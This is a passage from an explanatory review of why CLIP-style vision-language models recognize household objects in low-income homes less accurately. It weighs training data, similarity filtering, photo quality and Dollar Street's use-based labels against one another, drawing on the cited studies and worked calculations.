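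The three collections were random samples of the same material, so the hundredfold increase added distinct images of poor homes without changing their share of training. Suppose one pair in 10,000 showed the inside of a poor home. The smallest collection would then have 100,000 such pairs, each used 100 times in training, and the largest would have 10 million, each used once. Yet accuracy for the poorest group rose by only 2.6 points for ViT-B and 1.8 for ViT-H, and did not rise at all for ViT-L.

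A shortage of distinct lower-income images therefore cannot explain much of the gap at this scale. Their low share of the training data could still explain it, because that share was the same for every model in the experiment. *SigLIP 2* is consistent with this, as its models were trained on 10 billion images and still have gaps of 28 points or more.

The extra data did help with other tasks. After seeing ten labeled photographs per country, ViT-L identified the country of a Dollar Street photograph 41.7% of the time when trained on 100 billion different pairs, compared with 35.9% when trained on 10 billion. As in Pouget and colleagues' experiment, a model could get better at identifying where a photograph came from without getting much better at naming the objects in poor homes.

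Wang and colleagues also raised the share of seven languages that are rare in the data, including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, to 1% each, which increased their combined share from 0.8% to 7%. Retrieval in those languages improved considerably. On Dollar Street, ViT-L's overall accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the number of training pairs. The income gap narrowed from 29.7 to 29.0 points with 1 billion pairs and from 30.4 to 27.8 with 100 billion, but widened from 29.8 to 30.3 with 10 billion.

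These mixed results are weak evidence against the data view. The added captions were not translated, while zero-shot classification used English labels, so the experiment may have had the same problem as Pouget and colleagues' untranslated data. Web pages in Hindi or Swahili may also show few poor homes.

### How filtering can repeat the bias

Developers rarely train on all the image-text pairs they collect, because much web text has little to do with the image beside it. They often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its text, and keep only the pairs that score above a cut-off. This is called similarity filtering. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists the cut-offs for several well-known datasets. LAION-400M used 0.30 and the English part of LAION-5B used 0.28. DataComp kept the top 30% of pairs, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with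 the ViT-B/32 encoder.

If CLIP gives lower scores to pictures from poor homes, the filter can pass its bias on to new models:

1. CLIP learns from data with few pictures of poor homes and gives such pictures low scores.
2. A developer uses CLIP as a filter, which removes a larger share of the pictures from poor homes than of those from rich ones.
3. A new model learns from the remaining data, where poor homes are even rarer, and it too gives them low scores.
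4. Another developer uses the new model as a filter.

A small difference in average scores could matter as much when filtering training data as in a search with a cut-off. The ViT-B/32 averages were 0.233 for the poor quartile and 0.256 for the rich one. Assuming the same bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 1.3% of photographs from poor homes would pass a cut-off of 0.30, compared with 7.1% of those from rich homes. If 10% of a collection's photographs came from poor homes and the rest from rich homes, filtering would reduce the share from poor homes to about 2%.

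The calculation assumes that images and captions from the web would have the same average scores and spread as those in the example. The real effect could be much smaller or larger, because web captions differ from topic prompts. The averages come from prompts such as "This is a photo of a refrigerator", which fit a clay jug badly. Someone who published a picture of the jug might caption it "clay water jug", and the picture and caption could then score well together. Other web captions are uninformative or written to attract search engines, and their quality may depend on who published the picture.

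#### What the filters remove

Hong and colleagues compared DataComp's collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs before and after similarity filtering. The filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than to other countries. It also removed a larger share of the data for some groups that were already underrepresented, which they call exclusion amplification. Pairs from stock-photo websites passed at much higher rates than average. These findings match the second step of the feedback process for geography, but the study did not classify images by household income.

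The language of a caption can also determine whether filtering keeps an image. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), filtered 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp. English captions made up about a third of the raw pairs but dominated the highest-scoring fifth. When the researchers translated all the captions into English and filtered the pairs again, those with captions originally in other languages made up most of the top fifth.

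They trained one CLIP model on the top 30% of pairs as scored with the original captions, and another on the top 30% as scored with the translations. The second model did better on 28 of 38 tasks. Its accuracy on GeoDE was higher by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the largest gain was 5.5 points, for photographs from Africa. Dollar Street was among the tasks that improved most, but the regional breakdown is for GeoDE, which does not record incomes.

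The improvement came from changing which images passed the filter. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the images that had passed with their original captions and only translated the captions, performance fell, probably because machine translation introduced errors. African languages made up only a small part of the training data even after translation, so the gain for Africa did not require many captions in those languages.

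Broader data improved ImageNet accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' study but reduced it in Pouget and colleagues' study, likely in part because Nguyen and colleagues' collection was much smaller. Their English-only model had just 16 million well-matched pairs, so adding good pairs in other languages helped. Google's models had far more English pairs available, and every non-English pair took up training time that an English one could have used. Whether broader data reduces accuracy on Western benchmarks may therefore depend on the size of the collection.

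#### What filtering did to the income gap

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on models' accuracy by income. They compared three collections of 5 billion pairs: a random sample of English pairs, a set of English pairs that CLIP had selected, and a set selected by another model that they had trained to recognize well-matched pairs. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for ViT-L models after 30 billion training examples, again converted from error rates:

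| Training data | ImageNet | Dollar Street | Up to $200 | Above $1,998 | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered English | 75.7 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 65.7 | 32.7 |
| CLIP filter | 76.1 | 48.6 | 32.1 | 62.2 | 30.1 |
| Other filter | 73.6 | 52.9 | 33.3 | 67.3 | 33.9 |

The CLIP filter slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet and reduced it on Dollar Street. Dollar Street accuracy fell more for rich homes (3.4 points) than for poor ones (0.8 points), so the income gap shrank. The gap was also smaller with the CLIP filter at all four earlier checkpoints the paper reports, but these come from the same training runs, so they are not independent confirmation.

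This is the opposite of what the feedback process predicts for the income gap, but it is not an improvement for poor homes. The loss on Dollar Street fits the concern that CLIP removes useful pictures of household objects, evidently including some that helped with richer homes.

The other filter had nearly the opposite effect. It raised Dollar Street accuracy by 2.3 points, mostly for homes above the poorest group, and widened the income gap by 1.2 points, but landmark accuracy fell from 55.8% to 29.8%. The landmark result supports Wang and colleagues' warning that filters can reduce cultural diversity, but a filter that removes landmarks may still keep recognizable pictures of household objects.

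The experiment covers only one round of filtering, and the baseline already excluded captions in other languages. The feedback process could still widen the gap over several rounds or when a filter is applied to global data. For now, the evidence that filters exclude non-Western material is much stronger than the evidence that they increase the income gap.

Broader data can still help after filtering. Pouget and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a filter they had trained on global data, which removed about 60% of the pairs. The translated model still scored higher than the English one on Dollar Street, 48.3% to 46.1%, although they trained only one model of each kind for this comparison.

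### Whether the number of images per class matters

Gustafson and colleagues present evidence against a simple version of the data view, that models fail on a class because they have seen too few images of it. If that were true, models should do better on classes with more images. The researchers counted the images of each class in ImageNet-21k and compared the counts with models' top-5 accuracy on the matching Dollar Street topics. The correlations were below 0.25 for every model tested, so the counts explained at most about 6% of the variation in accuracy between classes. The researchers conclude that class imbalance in the training data explains very little of the models' errors.

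That conclusion does not extend to the income gap. ImageNet-21k has a single count for stoves, so the count cannot explain why a model recognizes a stove in a rich home but misses one in a poor home. The relevant number is how many training images show stoves like those in poor homes, and it can be low even for a large class. Suppose a collection had 1,200 images of stoves, 10 of them from poor homes, and 300 images of chickens, 60 of them from poor homes. Stoves would have four times as many images in total but only a sixth as many from poor homes. If stoves in poor homes also vary more, those 10 images would cover even less of the variety.

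A weak correlation can also hide a real effect of numbers, because extra examples matter most when there are few of them. Wang and colleagues describe the usual relationship between a model's error rate and the amount of training data, x, as

error rate = αx^(−c) + ε

where α and c are positive constants that determine how the error falls, and ε is the error that remains however much data the model gets. If c were 0.5 and ε were 0, going from 100 to 200 images would cut the error rate by 29%, while going from 1,100 to 1,200 would cut it by only 4%. Gustafson and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data and can understate a curve of this kind.

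The models in this comparison were also trained on ImageNet-21k, at least in their final stage. CLIP learned from captioned web images, where the number of pictures per word may be very different from that in ImageNet-21k, so the correlations do not measure how CLIP's accuracy depends on its own training data.

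## The view that photographs of poorer homes are of lower quality

Models might also miss objects in poor homes because the photographs are harder to make out. A cheap camera records less detail, a room with one small window has dark corners, and a photographer in a cramped kitchen may not be able to step back far enough to fit in the whole stove. These problems would make any object harder to recognize, even one that looks the same everywhere and is common in training data.

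Some of the recall figures fit this view. An open hand looks much the same at any income, yet CLIP found 86.0% of the "hand palm" photographs in the rich quartile and only 48.3% in the poor one. Improvised objects can't explain the gap, and web data contain plenty of pictures of hands. Worse photographs might explain it, but so might differences in skin color or competition from similar topics such as "hand back".

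"Quality" can refer to the file (resolution and compression), the capture (light, blur and framing) or the scene (clutter and things that block the view). A better camera improves the file and a better photographer improves the capture, but neither removes clutter from the room.

In any of these senses, low quality contributes to the income gap only if it is more common in photographs of poor homes or reduces accuracy more there. Suppose bad lighting lowers accuracy by 20 points wherever it occurs, and affects 30% of photographs from poor homes and 10% of those from rich ones. It would add 4 points to the gap. If it affected 30% of both, it would cause more errors overall but would not widen the gap.

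### Resolution and compression

There is fairly good evidence against the idea that smaller or lower-resolution image files explain the lower accuracy. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found that Dollar Street photographs from Africa have a median resolution of 14.16 megapixels, compared with 13.31 for Europe and between 10 and 11 for Asia and the Americas. These figures are by region, not income, but Africa supplies more than half of the images in Gustafson and colleagues' low-income group. Nwatu and colleagues also judged that image sizes differed too little between locations to affect a model.

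Gustafson and colleagues directly tested whether image quality is linked to accuracy, using each image's DPI (dots per inch). The correlation between DPI and top-5 accuracy was −0.035 for CLIP and between −0.003 and −0.026 for the five other models. Images with a higher DPI were recognized slightly less often, which is the opposite of what the quality view predicts, though the correlations are tiny.

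However, DPI is a weak measure of quality because it is a setting in the file that tells a printer how closely to space the dots. A photograph 3,000 pixels wide prints 10 inches wide at 300 DPI and about 42 inches wide at 72 DPI, but the pixels are identical. A blurred, underexposed picture can have a higher DPI than a sharp one. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence about the capture or the scene, though Gustafson and colleagues conclude from them that "image quality" explains very little of the models' errors.

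A better reason to doubt that resolution matters is that the models discard most of it. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder shrinks every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000. A 14-megapixel photograph has about 280 times as many. A quarter of Dollar Street's images have 1.85 megapixels or less, but 1.85 megapixels is still 37 times what the encoder uses. Only the smallest files, which go down to 6,400 pixels, have fewer pixels than that.

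Compression could still matter, because shrinking an image does not remove every trace of how a camera or program processed it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 image encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. They compressed photographs at six levels and trained a simple classifier to identify the level from the embedding alone. For some contrastive vision-language models, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

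They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among pictures of other things. This was harder when those pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. For some models, the share of searches that ranked the right picture first fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. Contrastive vision-language models were the most affected.

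This shows that a camera can influence retrieval even when people would barely notice the difference. But Ramos and colleagues used images as queries. With a text query, traces of the camera would lower a photograph's rank only if they moved its embedding away from that of the text. They did not test whether this happens, and they did not examine household income.

### Who brought the camera

Gapminder sent photographers to the homes, whereas the argument about cheap cameras assumes that poor families took their own pictures. According to Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, Gapminder made considerable efforts to send professionals to poor and isolated places, such as a rural household in Myanmar. One photographer is credited with 7,574 pictures on the Dollar Street website. Gapminder's page *Zoriah Miller* lists the ten countries where he worked, including Malawi, Burkina Faso, Haiti and the United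 States.

Some differences in equipment probably remain, because volunteers took some of the photographs and Gapminder has been collecting them since 2014. The dataset's documentation lists the photographers' hardware only as "cameras". If professionals mainly photographed poor homes and volunteers photographed their richer neighbors, the better cameras would have been used in the poor homes.

Cheap cameras could matter much more in a collection of pictures that families took themselves. If so, the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes would be larger in ordinary use than on Dollar Street, which has no pictures from cheap cameras.

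### Dark photographs

The best evidence for this view is that darker lighting is associated with CLIP's errors on images from low-income homes. In Gustafson and colleagues' annotations, it had an error ratio of +0.9 for these homes, behind only texture and occlusion. It was also among the top factors for errors in Africa, at +0.8.

If this ratio works as the one for texture appears to, darker lighting is 1.9 times as common among CLIP's low-income errors as among all photographs. How much of the gap it could explain depends on how many photographs are dark. If annotators had marked 10% of all images as darker, these would make up 19% of low-income errors. Correcting all of those errors would raise low-income accuracy by about 6 points, a quarter of the 25.7-point gap. Darker lighting could explain the whole gap only if annotators had marked about 41% of all images as darker.

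The 6 points in that example would be an upper limit, because the model would still fail to recognize some of the dark photographs if they were well lit. A dark kitchen may also have an earth floor, and an open fire instead of the stove that the model associates with kitchens. In high-income homes, quite different factors accompanied CLIP's errors, so either dark photographs of poor homes are darker than those of rich homes, or darkness partly reflects other things that make a picture hard to recognize. The annotators recorded only whether a photograph was darker, not by how much, so their marks can't show which explanation is right.

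The same results weaken the argument about cramped spaces. A photographer with no room to step back will often cut off part of the object, but Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP was much less likely to misclassify photographs with a partial view, perhaps because a close-up fills the frame with the right object.

#### Is a dim room a fault?

How dark a photograph looks depends on both the room and the photographer. In dim light, a photographer can keep the shutter open longer, raise the sensor's sensitivity, open the lens wider or use a flash. Each has drawbacks: a slow shutter blurs anything that moves, high sensitivity adds noise, and a wide lens opening keeps less of the room in focus. A skilled photographer can therefore make a dim room look brighter, but the photograph won't always be as clear as one of a well-lit room.

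Brightening the room may also be wrong for a project that documents how people live. If a family cooks by the light from a doorway, an accurate photograph of their kitchen will be dark, and it would be odd to call that darkness a defect in the picture.

Whether the darkness comes from the photography or from the home matters more for the remedy than for the explanation. If darkness causes some of the errors, it does so in either case. But if the home itself is dark, better photography would fix the benchmark but not the underlying problem, because the people who live there will take their own pictures in the same light, and the model would have to learn to handle them.

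### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, who can't easily check lighting or framing. The study does not concern income, but it shows how to separate the quality of a picture from its content.

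To compare collections fairly, researchers gave the models classification tasks with the same number of labels and images for each collection. Average zero-shot accuracy was 51.5% on two collections of images taken by blind and low-vision users, ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, and 66.5% on two collections of web images. The gap averaged 15 points, ranging from 6.7 for the best version of CLIP to 22.8 for the worst.

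Annotators had marked the photographs in ORBIT and VizWiz for faults such as blur and bad lighting. ORBIT also contains objects that only blind and low-vision people use, such as guide canes. Massiceti and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the ORBIT results:

log-odds of a correct result = a + b × faults + c × disability object + d × (faults × disability object)

Here b gives the effect of each fault, c the effect of the object being one of these specialized items, and d any extra effect when both occur together. For VizWiz, which has no such objects, they used only the faults. The table converts the results to average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the other characteristics held constant:

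| Characteristic | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotated viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
| Occlusion | −9 | −14 |
| Bad lighting | −23 | −8 |
| Disability object | −29 | Not tested |

Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but raised it in ORBIT. ORBIT users started each video with the camera close to the object, so the badly framed pictures were often close-ups. The higher accuracy on these pictures is consistent with CLIP's success with partial views in Dollar Street.

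Quality, content and wording all mattered. CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate when the label described an object by its material ("plastic") than by its color ("yellow"). These figures are not shares of the 15-point gap, because they don't account for how many pictures each fault affects. A fault that lowers accuracy by 23 points on one picture in ten lowers average accuracy by only 2.3 points.

Most of the faults did no more harm to accuracy for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. Occlusion, for example, lowered accuracy by about 7 points for disability objects and 9 for others. But clutter did more harm to the unfamiliar ones. When the users filmed objects among other items instead of alone, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 50.9% for ordinary objects and from 41.8% to 25.8% for the wider group of objects that assist blind people. If clutter affects unusual household objects in the same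 way, it could widen the income gap even if rich homes were just as crowded.

Massiceti and colleagues also gave CLIP five example pictures of each object and had it match new pictures to the examples, without any text. For objects filmed alone, accuracy rose to 86.2% for disability objects and 88.3% for others, which cut the gap from 17.1 points to 2.1. These pictures therefore contained enough information for CLIP to identify most of the objects. In cluttered scenes, a gap of 14.6 points remained.

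### Training on the photographs themselves

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found a similar result for Dollar Street. They tested seven types of conventional classifier on the 96 topics with ImageNet counterparts. Average top-5 accuracy was 18.0% in the lowest income quartile and 57.4% in the highest. They then trained one of the models, a ResNet, on Dollar Street photographs and tested it on homes it had not seen. Its accuracy averaged 75.0% and was about the same in all four quartiles.

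This result should not have been possible if photographs of poor homes were too dark or blurred to show what they contained. It is strong evidence that the photographs do contain the necessary information. It also counts against the idea that objects in poor homes are too varied for a model to learn.

The ResNet result does not rule out a milder version of the quality view, in which models fail on dim pictures because their training data included few of them. The ResNet's training covered both the objects and the conditions in which they were photographed. It also limited the model's choices to the dataset's topics, which makes the task easier, and a model could use the look of a room to guess what someone was likely to photograph there. The ResNet was also not a contrastive model, so CLIP might respond differently.

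### Tests that would settle the matter

Several experiments have varied the conditions while keeping the objects the same. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) reports CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, in percent, when one condition changes at a time:

| What varies | CLIP, 400 million training images | CLIP, 2 billion training images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.1 | 31.9 |
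| Pose | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Size in the picture | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| Background | 23.6 | 26.8 |
| Color of the light | 28.3 | 31.9 |

*Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) likewise found that CLIP's accuracy varied greatly across 144 views of the same 3D objects. Pose therefore causes many errors, but in Dollar Street it differs little between income groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The table covers the color of the light but not its brightness, so dim rooms could still be a factor.

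In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied exposure. They displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them 202,000 times, with the ceiling lamps on or off and different camera settings. A model performed best with the settings that made the picture resemble its training data, rather than those that people would find attractive. This suggests that low quality is partly another form of distribution shift. But a screen gives off its own light, so switching off the lamps did not darken the objects in the pictures as it would darken objects in a kitchen.

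None of these experiments measures an income gap. Three tests on Dollar Street would, and no published study appears to have carried them out:

- Darken, blur and compress photographs of rich homes until they match those of poor homes, then repeat the search. The resulting fall in recall would show how much of the gap these faults could produce. Digital darkening only approximates a dim room, however.
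- Measure the brightness and sharpness of every photograph, add both to a regression of accuracy on income, and see how far the effect of income shrinks. This could overcorrect, because a well-exposed picture of a mud wall is darker than one of white tiles.
- Compare poor and rich homes that the same person photographed, which would remove most differences in equipment and skill. Miller's pictures from Malawi to the United States are an obvious place to start, though the machine learning version of the dataset does not name photographers, so researchers would have to match its images to Gapminder's website.

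## The view that the labels misdescribe what the photographs show

Some Dollar Street topics are odd names for what the photographs show, though the explanations so far treat them as the right answers. If a picture of a leaf has the topic "toilet paper", ranking it low for "toilet paper" matches how most English speakers use the term. The low ranking still reduces recall for poor homes, so part of the measured income gap may come from the benchmark rather than the model.

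DeVries and colleagues noted in 2019 that a few Dollar Street classes group objects by use, so photographs labelled "refrigerators" in lower-income homes may show pots and pans that keep things cool. They did not count how many photographs this affects.

In their 2023 paper, Nwatu and colleagues write that their examples of grass and newspaper used as toilet paper are not meant to highlight CLIP's failures, since the model "would be expected to perform poorly" on them. Yet such photographs count as misses in the paper's recall figures. The study dropped subjective topics but kept "toilet paper" and "refrigerator".

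### Labels by use and labels by kind

A label can describe an object by its kind or by how someone uses it. The two descriptions usually match in rich homes, where people sleep on beds and clean their teeth with toothbrushes, but they are more likely to differ in poor homes.

Dollar Street often labels objects by their use because of how Gapminder built it. Photographers worked through a list of topics in each home, so a picture for "toothbrush" shows whatever the family cleans its teeth with. Gapminder lists "household function" among the tags it gives every photograph, and Gaviria Rojas and colleagues write that the pictures were "tagged by function". Labeling by use suits the project's message, stated in Gapminder's *Contribute to Dollar Street*, that people everywhere have the same needs and differ mainly in what they can afford. Visitors can see this only if the chewing stick appears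 next to the electric toothbrush.

The machine learning version of the dataset uses the same tags differently, to name the kinds of object shown. Its documentation describes the label column as a list of "all possible objects shown in each image". A photograph of a bare hand with the topic "toothbrush" does not fit that description.

Labeling photographs by an object's use can create an income gap in recall. Suppose the label "toilet paper" covers 20 photographs from rich homes, all of paper rolls, and 20 from poor homes, 8 of rolls and 12 of leaves or water. A model that finds every roll but none of the leaves or water has a recall of 100% for the rich homes and 40% for the poor ones, although it recognizes toilet paper equally well in both.

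Some photographs do not contain the information needed to label an object by its use. A hand that someone uses as a toothbrush looks like any other hand. Dollar Street has 552 photographs with the topic "toothbrush" and 492 with the topic "hand palm". A model that ranked bare hands high for "toothbrush" would fill much of its 552 results with ordinary palms and push out real toothbrushes.

### How often people reject the labels

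Gustafson and colleagues' annotators, who were from Indonesia, marked how photographs differed from the prototypes and answered whether they agreed with each topic. They rejected the topic for 2,476 images, or 18.1%. That percentage fits the roughly 14,000 images that the team annotated, although the paper describes it as a share of the Dollar Street dataset. The 2,476 images are only 6.4% of the full collection.

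Gustafson and colleagues suspected that people in other regions might use the words differently, so they showed the 2,476 disputed images to a second group and collected 12,507 answers, about five per image. The paper describes this group inconsistently. The main text reports 79 annotators from six countries, but the appendix lists 44 from five: India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to the appendix, one person from each country judged each image, which fits the number of answers better.

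The share of answers rejecting the label varied widely between topics. It was highest for toilet paper, at 88.4%, followed by 83.5% for refrigerators and 79.3% for toothbrushes, and it was also above 70% for sofas and diapers. The least disputed topic was medication, at 10.0%. Fruit trees and plates of food were both at about 12%, while trash and cleaning floors were between 14% and 15%.

For the three most disputed topics, the annotators' alternative names included "clay pots", "stick", "leaf" and "bucket".

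These percentages appear to cover only the images that the first group had already disputed. Only ten topics have rates of 20% or less, which would be hard to reconcile with an overall dispute rate of 18.1% if the percentages covered every image. The 88.4% for "toilet paper" therefore means that when an Indonesian annotator objected to that label, people elsewhere nearly always agreed, not that most of the photographs show something else. For "medication", they usually thought the label was correct.

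Annotators from the photograph's own region rejected the label in 49.1% of cases, and annotators from other regions rejected it in 46.8%. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in how people understand the labels are not a significant source of variation. If "toilet paper" were the local name for a leaf, for example, people from the region should have accepted the label more often than people from elsewhere.

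The comparison has two weaknesses. Someone in Nigeria who does annotation work for a technology company may know little about life in a household on $50 a month. The second group also saw only images that an Indonesian annotator had rejected, so they would never have seen a label that sounded natural in Indonesia but wrong in Brazil.

Nearly half of the second group's answers rejected the label. If about half of the disputed labels are wrong, roughly 9% of the annotated images are mislabeled.

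Disputed labels and income gaps tend to affect the same topics. Toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks are among both the ten most disputed topics and the ten with the widest income gaps in CLIP's classification accuracy. With about a hundred topics, chance would produce an overlap of about one. But the other six topics with wide gaps, including bathrooms, living rooms and shaving, are not among the most disputed. The overlap could also result from how the first group judged the photographs. They saw each one next to three prototypes, most of them probably from richer homes, and may have rejected some correct labels because the object looked unusual.

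Some researchers consider the labels reliable. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) call them "high-quality ground truth class labels", arguing that the households took and labeled the photographs themselves. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the label-agreement study. The paper's account of who took the pictures conflicts with Gapminder's, but even if it were right, the argument would be incomplete. A family knows best what it uses as a refrigerator, but "refrigerator" may not be the name of the object it uses.

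### Renaming the objects with language models

In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, published in December 2025, Nwatu and colleagues tried to record both the use and the kind of each object. ("Affordance" is a term from psychology for what an object allows someone to do.) Language models did most of the work, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote a short description of the function of each of 270 topics. For "bed", this was "object that provides a place to sleep".
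2. LLaVA, a generative vision-language model, wrote a caption for each photograph.
3. GPT-4 compared the caption with the function and named the object that fitted both, such as "straw mat".
4. GPT-4o compared these names with the original topics and identified mismatches.

The researchers also checked random entries for errors and rewrote 1,458 object names by hand, including those that the models had left blank or called unidentifiable. This is about 4% of the number of photographs in the collection.

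The paper reports that label misalignment, a mismatch between the topic and the identified object, averages 38.25% across topics. Its later discussion restates this as 38.25% of topics having misaligned labels. These claims differ because a topic with one misaligned photograph in a hundred would count fully toward the second figure but hardly at all toward the first. The first reading matches how the paper presents the result. However, an average across topics is not a share of photographs, because a topic with one image can count as much as one with 500.

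The figure probably overstates how many labels are wrong. Many topics are activities, and a photograph of someone "washing clothes" may show a tub or a river. The label is correct even though neither object's name matches the topic. LLaVA's captions are another source of error. Its image encoder is a version of CLIP, so LLaVA may misdescribe objects in poor homes more often than those in rich ones. If it called a clay stove a pot, the procedure could record a mismatch even though Dollar Street's label was correct.

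Nwatu and colleagues had people check only part of this work. They recruited 21 participants, three each from China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia. For each country, the three participants judged whether the function descriptions fitted 30 photographs. They approved 90% on average, from 86.7% in Nigeria to 96.7% in Romania. Agreement between participants, corrected for chance, was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect, though this measure tends to be low when nearly everyone answers yes.

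The participants' 90% supports the distinction between use and kind, because they mostly accepted that the photographs showed things with the stated function, even though the names of those things often seemed to differ from the topics. It does not validate the 38.25%, because the participants did not check the object names or the mismatches.

The human annotators' dispute rate of 18.1% is less than half the Atlas figure. Part of the difference may be because Gustafson and colleagues used only topics with ImageNet counterparts. Neither study reports its rate by income. The Atlas's examples suggest that badly fitting labels are more common for photographs of poor homes, but they cannot show how much more common.

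### Whether a miss is a model error

Suppose a student searches for "beds" to learn how people around the world sleep. If the results contain no mats, the student will get a false impression, regardless of how dictionaries define "bed". Aspen Public Radio's *PHOTOS* (2017) describes a similar problem with a Google image search for "toilet", which returned white ceramic toilets typical of high-income countries. The student cannot easily correct the search, because asking for a "charpai" requires already knowing the word.

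Someone choosing pictures for a catalog of bed frames has the opposite problem. For that person, straw mats are wrong results. Both people type the same word, so whether a missing photograph is an error depends on whether the query asks for a kind of object or for a use. Four photographs from the Atlas show how the answer changes:

| Photograph | Home and monthly income | Dollar Street topic | Correct by kind? | Correct by use? |
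|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charpai, a woven bed on a frame | Nepal, $172 | Bed | Yes | Yes |
| Straw mat | Malawi, $39 | Bed | Doubtful | Yes |
| Charcoal | Malawi, $84 | Toothpaste | No | Yes |
| Fingers | India, $49 | Toothbrush | No | Yes, but the picture may not show the use |

A charpai is a bed, so a model that misses it has made a mistake even under the label view. The mat is a harder case, because people disagree about whether a bed needs a frame. Charcoal is harder still. The Atlas also contains a photograph of charcoal from a home in Togo with the topic "stove/hob", so the same material is correct for two unrelated topics, depending on how the family uses it.

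The word "stove" also caused a problem for GeoDE, the collection that records region but not income. To build it, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid workers in six world regions to photograph objects by name. They received too few pictures of stoves until they defined the word as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". Some workers had apparently not thought of their own cooking equipment as a stove. The definition solved the problem for GeoDE, but it leaves out the charcoal stoves that Dollar Street includes. For other objects, the researchers broadened the category instead, with names such as "hairbrush/comb" and "toothpaste/toothpowder".

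Nwatu and colleagues cite the GeoDE experience in their 2023 paper and propose "flexible labels" that take account of the person who supplied the picture. They also want people from all income groups and countries to take part in labeling. A benchmark with separate labels for kind and use could then count the straw mat as correct for a query about sleeping but not for one about bed frames. The Atlas provides material for such a benchmark, and its retrieval tests include queries by use.

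### How much of the gap the labels could explain

A simple calculation gives the share of photographs from poor homes that would need misleading labels to account for a whole gap. Assume that the model never succeeds on those photographs, that it does equally well on all others in both groups, and that every label in rich homes fits. Then

share needed = 1 − (result for poor homes ÷ result for rich homes)

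where the result is either accuracy or recall. For classification, CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 66.9% in Gustafson and colleagues' low-income group and 92.6% in their high-income group, so the labels would have to mislead in 28% of low-income photographs. That is possible, given that annotators disputed 18.1% of labels overall. It is still a lot, because people in the second round rejected only about half of the disputed labels, and CLIP probably classifies some badly labeled photographs correctly when it has five guesses.

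Wrong labels may explain much of the retrieval gap for some topics, but something else must cause it for others. To account for the difference in recall between the poor and rich quartiles, the share of photographs with wrong labels would have to be 92% for "toilet paper", 60% for "wall clock" and 44% for "hand palm". The share for toilet paper is high but conceivable, whereas it is not conceivable that nearly half of the photographs labelled "hand palm" show something else.

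Recalculating the income gap using only photographs whose labels nobody disputes would test this view. Gustafson and colleagues' public data make this possible for classification, because the data include each household's income and whether the first annotator agreed with the label. Their paper does not report the result, and no other published study appears to have calculated it.

The result would depend heavily on how CLIP performs on the disputed photographs. Suppose annotators disputed 20% of low-income labels and none of the high-income ones. If CLIP had misclassified all the disputed photographs, removing them would raise its low-income accuracy to 83.6% and cut the gap from 25.7 points to 9.0. If it had classified half of them correctly, removing them would raise accuracy only to 71.1% and leave a gap of 21.5 points.

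Even the real calculation would need careful interpretation. Annotators may have disputed some labels because the picture was unclear or the object looked unfamiliar, so removing those photographs would also remove some of the effects of image quality and appearance. Repeating the calculation for retrieval would require a new search, since a topic with fewer correct photographs has a shorter list of results. Searching for the disputed objects by their ordinary names would also help. If CLIP found the clay jugs under "clay jug" as easily as it finds electric refrigerators under "refrigerator", the original topic label would be the likely cause of the misses.

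One existing result partly fills the gap in the evidence. Greene and colleagues found that classification accuracy rose with income for just four types of room, whose labels seem less open to dispute than "toilet paper". But in a home with one room, "bedroom" may also describe how the room is used rather than what the photograph shows.

The other result comes from the GeoDE dataset, for which workers submitted photos of named objects and a quality team checked every image. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder classified 85.8% of images from Europe correctly and 78.7% of those from Africa. It recognized over 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. Mislabeled images, such as a leaf labeled "toilet paper", are very unlikely to explain these differences.

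But the regional gap is much smaller on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. For the best-performing CLIP model in their study, Richards and colleagues found a gap between Europe and Africa of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 points on GeoDE. Dollar Street's labelling of objects by use rather than kind may explain some of the difference, but so may GeoDE's photo rules, which required good lighting, no blur and an object filling at least a quarter of the picture. GeoDE also probably includes few of the poorest homes, where use and kind differ most.

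## Whether rewording the query recovers the missed images

If CLIP misses a photograph of a clay jug when the query is "refrigerator" but finds it when the query is reworded, at least part of the mismatch came from the original query. Rewording changes only the text embedding, so the image embedding must already have held enough information to find the jug.

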